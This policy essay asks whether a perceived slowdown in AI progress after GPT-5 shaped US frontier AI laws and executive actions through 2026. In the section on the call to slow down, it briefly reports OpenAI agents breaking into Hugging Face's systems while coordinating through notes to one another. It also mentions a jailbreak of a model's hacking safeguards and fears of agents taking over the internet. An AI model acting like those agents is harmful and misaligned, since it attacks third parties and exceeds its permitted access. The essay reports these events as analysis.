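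Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The business group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it reduced "patchwork policy". But in November, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had objected that a company could comply with California's SB 53 by announcing that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, and had praised the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safeguards.

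A simpler explanation than the slowdown narrative is that California had just enacted a weaker law that the industry could accept. But because Hochul copied that law, any effect the narrative had on California's September amendments would have carried over to New York. If talk of a slowdown had helped persuade California legislators to choose a $500 million threshold, New York would have adopted the same figure even if no one in Albany had mentioned GPT-5.

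### Congress

The week Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to collect data from advanced AI developers on the risk of harmful incidents, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's descent into slop*. Kasten, who had reported Washington's gloomy view of GPT-5 in August, called the bill's language a substantial step forward on loss of control and on AI that schemes against its developers. Hawley and Richard Durbin, a Democrat, also introduced a bill that would let people sue AI developers in federal court for harms such as injury or defamation.

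Less than two months after the GPT-5 launch, some members of both parties were willing to support rules for frontier AI, including rules about the danger that proponents of the slowdown narrative dismissed most firmly. But a senator can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing, and Cooley still described an "absence of federal legislation" in March 2026.

A second attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed in autumn 2025, after the Senate rejected the first by 99–1 in July. On 3 December, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote of "another preemption defeat". If the slowdown narrative had convinced Congress that AI safety rules were pointless, preemption should have become easier. Members had other reasons to protect state laws, so the second failure does not prove that they rejected the narrative, but it is hard to reconcile with a large effect.

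Supporters of preemption did not need the narrative either. Dean Ball, who left a White House job that August, wrote that people who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 were "fooling themselves". By early October he had published a proposal to block some kinds of state AI laws for three years while imposing transparency requirements on frontier developers.

### The executive order and pressure on the states

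President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm expected the government to make three arguments, none of which depends on how fast AI is improving: that varying state rules interfere with interstate commerce, that compulsory safety disclosures violate freedom of speech, and that some state rules against bias force models to give false answers. It also warned that the government might withhold federal money from states that enforced their AI laws.

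Trump's order did not cancel any state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported her plan to copy SB 53 on the day Trump signed the order. His intention to act was already known, so the threat may have made her more inclined to use a text that another state had already enacted.

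The order is more closely connected to the narrative's supporters. Sacks defended it, and Krishnan wrote that same month that AGI timelines "keep expanding". But the administration had been hostile to AI regulation from its first days. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on the day he took office in January 2025. The following month, Vice President Vance warned that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. GPT-5 gave officials a new example to support a view they already held.

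By April 2026, White House officials were directly pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills that would impose safety and transparency requirements on AI companies, according to an Axios report cited by Platformer. GPT-5 had been out for eight months by then, so if either state dropped its bill, White House pressure would be a much more obvious explanation than the model's reception.

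In July 2026, Illinois went further than California or New York by enacting SB 315, which requires the kind of yearly outside audit that California had removed from its bill ten months earlier. Nair (2026) reported that by September, California bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors were also waiting for Newsom's decision. If the narrative had reduced support for audits, the effect was temporary. However, AI had advanced quickly in the meantime, so the renewed support does not show what legislators would have done if progress had really stalled.

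### The arguments opponents made

After SB 53 became law, opponents continued to object to its cost and to differences between states. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* had quoted Chamber of Progress's complaint that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". At the end of October, the American Innovators Network republished *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (Day, 2025), an opinion article criticizing state-by-state regulation.

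| Date in 2025 | Opponent | Bill | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Trade groups' joint letter (R Street Institute) | RAISE Act | Enforce existing laws; protect innovation and New York's position in technology |
| 10 June | AI Alliance | RAISE Act | Open source, startups, liability |
| 17 June | NetChoice (Hedger) | RAISE Act | Patchwork, liability, vague duties, innovation, free speech |
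| 17 June | CCIA | RAISE Act | Liability, innovation |
| 11 August | OpenAI (Lehane) | California's proposed rules | Duplicate rules, startups, competition with China |
| September | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet | SB 53 | Coverage of small developers, trade secrets, penalties, innovation |
| September | Chamber of Progress (Semafor) | SB 53 | Paperwork, unclear standards |
| By October | Chamber of Progress (Transformer) | RAISE Act | No clear benefit or urgency |
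| 31 October | Day | SB 53 | Patchwork, innovation |

At least seven of these nine statements mention damage to innovation or startups. At least three object to patchwork or duplicate rules, and at least three to liability for what other people do with a model. OpenAI emphasized competition with China most, while NetChoice referred more vaguely to "other nations". The China argument was more prominent in Washington, where Sacks and Trump used it repeatedly. Neither OpenAI's letter nor the business groups' September letter, as the committee quoted it, mentions GPT-5, slower progress or a failed prediction.

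Nine statements are a small sample, and lobbyists may have talked about a slowdown in meetings. But they had good reasons to avoid the subject in writing. Many represented companies that were telling customers and investors how quickly their products were improving. A lobbyist who wants a lower penalty or a longer deadline also does better to write about that clause than about the future of AI. The industry's complaints followed the legislation more closely than the news about AI. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that they had changed since SB 1047 to match the new bill's text.

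### What would reveal an effect

The slowdown narrative may have weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act even though both passed. Checking this would require dated drafts of both laws and the comments that companies and officials made on them. Some of this material should exist, since Bores said that he sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some replied in detail. The strongest evidence would be a company or legislator who accepted outside audits in July 2025, then rejected them in late August and gave slower progress as the reason. Emails in which Hochul's staff discussed GPT-5 while rewriting the RAISE Act would also be strong evidence.

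The slowdown narrative may have kept some bills from being introduced, an effect that is more plausible than one on introduced bills but harder to detect. Most state legislatures meet mainly in the first half of the year, so many members decide in the autumn what to propose in January. In 2025, they made those decisions while talk of a slowdown was still common. A legislator who lost interest in a bill on frontier AI that October might have left no record except a canceled meeting.

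Comparing frontier bills with state bills against bias in hiring software would be a better test than counting the bills introduced in 2026. SB 53 encouraged new bills by giving other states a text to copy, while Trump's order discouraged them, so a count would mix the two effects. The order threatened both frontier and hiring bills, but the case for a hiring bill does not depend on whether AGI is near. If, for example (these numbers are invented), frontier bills fell from 20 in 2025 to 10 in 2026 while hiring bills fell only from 40 to 36, that would suggest something besides the order had discouraged frontier bills. Researchers would then have to ask the legislators who dropped them whether the reason was GPT-5, a lack of public interest, or a belief that California had already dealt with the problem.

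## Did opposition to regulation depend on slow progress?

The Trump administration changed its policy on frontier AI in 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at hacking. The administration began reviewing some models before release and forced one off the market. But Trump, Sacks and Krishnan still opposed any law that would require developers to get approval, and their reasons had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

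### Before GPT-5

The Trump administration has opposed AI safety rules since its first week. Three days after revoking President Biden's order on safety testing, Trump signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer, this second order effectively ended the testing requirements.

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance gave two reasons for opposing AI regulation. He warned that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Neither reason depends on AI progress being slow, and the first assumes that it was fast.

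That June, the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that standards would no longer limit innovators. So the policy Sacks and Krishnan were defending was already in place when they declared in August 2025 that predictions of a sudden leap had failed.

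### The reaction to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave about 50 companies access. When it proposed extending access to about 120, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both these companies and its government customers, but Anthropic denied that it lacked capacity. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

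By early May, officials were discussing an executive order that could lead to formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give CAISI early access to their new models. Krishnan helped broker the agreement, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

Officials made this change in response to new evidence, but they did not have to accept anyone's forecast of superintelligence to do so. They had a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and they could expect other countries to have similar models soon. The change was also limited, as White House officials were pressing Republican legislators in two states that same spring to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

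The administration was divided too. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported internal debate over the security threat from advanced models. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he was concerned the policy could weaken America's technological lead. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that Trump had reportedly heard from Sacks and other technology leaders before cancelling.

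Trump signed an order on 2 June. Mitchell called the May version broader, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. If Lennett is right, the phone calls delayed the policy by less than two weeks and barely changed it.

### What the administration adopted

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

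All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It does not require tests for biological weapons or loss of control. Like a conditional rule, it has a measurement and a threshold, but the public cannot see the threshold and developers have no duty to act when a model crosses it.

On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met at the White House and agreed to a framework for carrying out the order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.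 It may also limit how a company's own staff use a model during the review, which would address a danger that many earlier proposals did not.

The administration had not published the framework by 10 September and did not plan to, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, instead wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public.

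### The order to withdraw Fable 5

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory approval, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a consumer version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

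The government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that holding every company to this standard would essentially stop new releases.

Sacks defended the government, saying it had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He thought a flaw that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition. The previous November, he had opposed SB 53 because he feared it would lead to companies needing Washington's permission to release a model.

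He could distinguish the two cases, since the government was responding to a specific flaw in one model, whereas an approval agency would delay every model, dangerous or not. But within weeks that distinction became harder to defend. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that when the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Fable on 30 June, Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

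In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The same day, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons, a comparison Sacks had dismissed in August 2025.

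Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures. So by June 2026, both sides accepted that the government could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they disagreed about whether it should follow published rules or use its discretion.

### Kimi K3 and the "FDA for AI"

Krishnan gave the Financial Times an interview on 3 July as he was leaving the White House. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He said such an agency was "never, never going to happen" under Trump. He objected that it would make a company hire "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model, and said the administration did not pick winners and losers.

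None of these objections depends on AGI timelines, which Krishnan had been talking about a year earlier. Lawyers cost the same however fast AI is advancing, and the delay may cost a company more when progress is fast. By saying "never", he also ruled out changing the policy in response to better evidence of danger.

Two weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of models' ability to write the visible parts of websites, and it cost roughly 40 percent less than leading American models. Sacks called this "concerning" and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for agencies to approve models in advance. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wanted "permissionless innovation", with the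 government addressing risks in a targeted way.

Kimi K3 was weak evidence for this because no American law required advance approval, so approval rules could not have caused Moonshot's success. The administration had itself imposed the main federal delays that summer, on Fable and GPT-5.6, and Sacks had defended the first of them five weeks earlier.

His better point was that China would not follow American rules. A country that relied on approval alone would still be exposed to Chinese open-weight models.

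In August 2025, Sacks found it reassuring that rival models were close in capability, because no company could dominate. In July 2026, he found it alarming that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was close to the American ones. These reactions are compatible if he welcomed competition among American companies and feared it from China. But both times he concluded that the United States should regulate less, which suggests that he had not based this conclusion on the gap between models.

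### The call to slow down

Industry leaders challenged the administration in September. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). His reasons included AI's growing ability to build its successors and a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reported that the agents had been struggling with security tests since May and had begun leaving one another notes, in which they shared partial attacks and divided the work.

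Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal work. He also asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss how to slow down safely. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down.

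Altman's position had changed considerably. In August 2025 OpenAI had urged California not to burden American companies in their race with China, but now he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

Trump rejected the proposal. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and stressed the American lead over China. He said the government could add guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

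In 2025, officials could point to a disappointing product as a reason for calm. Trump dismissed the danger in 2026 despite a recent cyberattack and warnings from the heads of three leading developers. He cited the American lead and his confidence in himself.

Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He argued that, since they were the frontier, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he accused them of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". In an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

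A company that slows down alone may lose customers, but getting its rivals to agree first may break antitrust law. A lawsuit filed in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, but it makes their request for legal protection easier to understand.

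Sacks was not alone in distrusting that request. The administration reportedly compared it to digging a moat against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they wanted safety talks to go ahead in another form. People therefore don't have to believe that AI has slowed down, or that the government should do nothing, to fear that big companies will use safety rules to protect themselves.

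### Sacks's alternative: liability

Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies. People harmed by a defective product can sue its maker, so a company that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it. For example, if a flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected cost is $100 million, and the company should be willing to spend up to that amount to fix it.

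This approach has the advantage of not depending on a forecast. Developers pay nothing if AI stalls at a harmless level and have more to lose if it becomes more dangerous. Legislators do not have to decide in advance which capabilities to worry about.

Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that companies releasing unsafe AI could face civil or even criminal cases. He told Bloomberg that the companies seemed to be offering safety in exchange for exemptions from antitrust law or liability. In the same interview, which the Chinese news site Ifeng summarized, he also accepted limited regulation, favoring standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors had no cozy relationship with any AI company. He had separately questioned the independence of METR, the best-known outside evaluator.

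Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. It would have a financial reason to refuse a $1 billion safeguard even if the safeguard prevented all $10 billion in expected harm. Victims might also be unable to prove which model a terrorist had used, or to collect from a foreign developer.

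Gary Marcus supported liability but objected to treating it as a substitute for regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he cited the investor Mark Cuban, who had asked Sacks whom he trusted to write new AI laws or adapt the old ones. A court has to decide how a careful developer would have behaved, and published safety plans, audits and incident reports would help. Europe is using both liability and regulation. It has the AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 it applies strict liability to software, so victims need not prove negligence.

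Sacks's proposal would also trouble some of his allies. Several trade groups that fought New York's RAISE Act in 2025 objected to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. An administration that seriously pursued liability would have to overcome the same objection.

### A talking point or independent reasons?

| Person | Before GPT-5 | August to December 2025 | 2026 |
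|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Revoked Biden's order on safety testing | Ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws | Created a voluntary review; rejected a coordinated slowdown |
| Sacks | Supported a moratorium on state AI laws | Said the predicted takeoff had not happened; opposed SB 53 | Opposed advance approval; accepted independent audits |
| Krishnan | Worked on the AI Action Plan | Called imminent AGI disproved; did not want California to set AI rules | Helped arrange early access; ruled out an approval agency |

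Slow progress may have been a convenient talking point rather than the basis for opposing regulation. All three men held their positions before GPT-5's disappointing release, and they still opposed mandatory approval, the central part of those positions, when AI progress sped up.

Alternatively, opponents of regulation may have had reasons all along that did not depend on slow progress. Vance worried about regulatory capture in February 2025, and Sacks made the same complaint that November and again the following summer. The concern therefore predates GPT-5, but it is unclear from their statements how much it mattered to them.

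Dean Ball is a clearer case because he opposes much AI regulation while expecting very fast progress. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, and he considered AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. But he feared that adopting the wrong rules too early would lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He made exceptions for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which he thought would help in almost any future.

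People who opposed regulation for reasons other than slow progress should still change their minds if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and would prevent one in ten catastrophes, each causing $1 trillion in damage. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is above 2 percent, because 0.02 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. Someone who put the chance at 1.5 percent in July 2025 and 1 percent after GPT-5 would have opposed the rule both times. The slowdown was relevant to their decision but didn't change it. But if events in 2026 raised their estimate to 3 percent, they should support the rule.

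Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute applied his reasons for opposing regulation even when doing so was inconvenient. He had called for a moratorium on AI regulation in April 2025, and in August 2026 he attacked the Trump administration's secret framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

Sacks's record is mixed. He opposed the antitrust waiver, which was consistent with valuing competition, and by then he was calling OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. But he defended the order against Fable, even though he had warned in 2025 that governments might use AI companies to control people. A secret threshold and an order that can withdraw a product overnight give officials more room for such abuse than SB 53's published safety plans do. His defense of the order suggests that he disliked permanent rules more than government power itself.

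His acceptance of audits also counts against the simplest version of the first reading. He had called SB 53 burdensome in 2025, and California had dropped mandatory audits from that law. By September 2026 he was open to them. He may have changed his mind because the dangers looked greater, or because members of both parties were already moving that way and audits were a milder alternative to approval.

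### Would slower progress have changed advocates' minds?

Supporters of regulation did not retreat in 2025 either, even when, like the *AI 2027* group, they pushed back their forecasts.

When AI progress sped up, some advocates asked for stronger regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53's reporting requirements in September 2025. By June 2026 it wanted the government to have standing authority to block models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to develop ways to control the pace of AI. If advocates strengthen their proposals after fast progress but never weaken them after slow progress, opponents can reasonably suspect them of counting only the evidence that favors regulation.

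The events of 2025 were a poor test of whether opposition to regulation depended on slow progress, because measured progress had not slowed. Advocates of regulation had little reason to withdraw a proposal over one disappointing product. Opponents faced a much harder test in 2026, when they had to consider a hacking model, an attack by AI agents and industry warnings.

The answer also depends on the proposal. An advocate could sensibly support incident reporting at any pace of progress. Marcus wanted regulation because companies were selling unreliable AI, and that reason would still have applied if progress had slowed. But some advocates might want to halt larger training runs because they fear that AI will soon improve itself. They should drop that proposal if several developers fall well below the trend for a year or more and AI is doing little to speed up their research.

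Few people on either side named such a condition in advance. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the situation "could change", but did not say what would change his mind about regulation. Among advocates, Karnofsky came closer with his if-then commitments. A law could extend that idea to the strictest proposals by making a power to block models expire after, say, five years unless independent tests had found a model above the threshold. If the tests did find one, opponents would have to accept the power's renewal.
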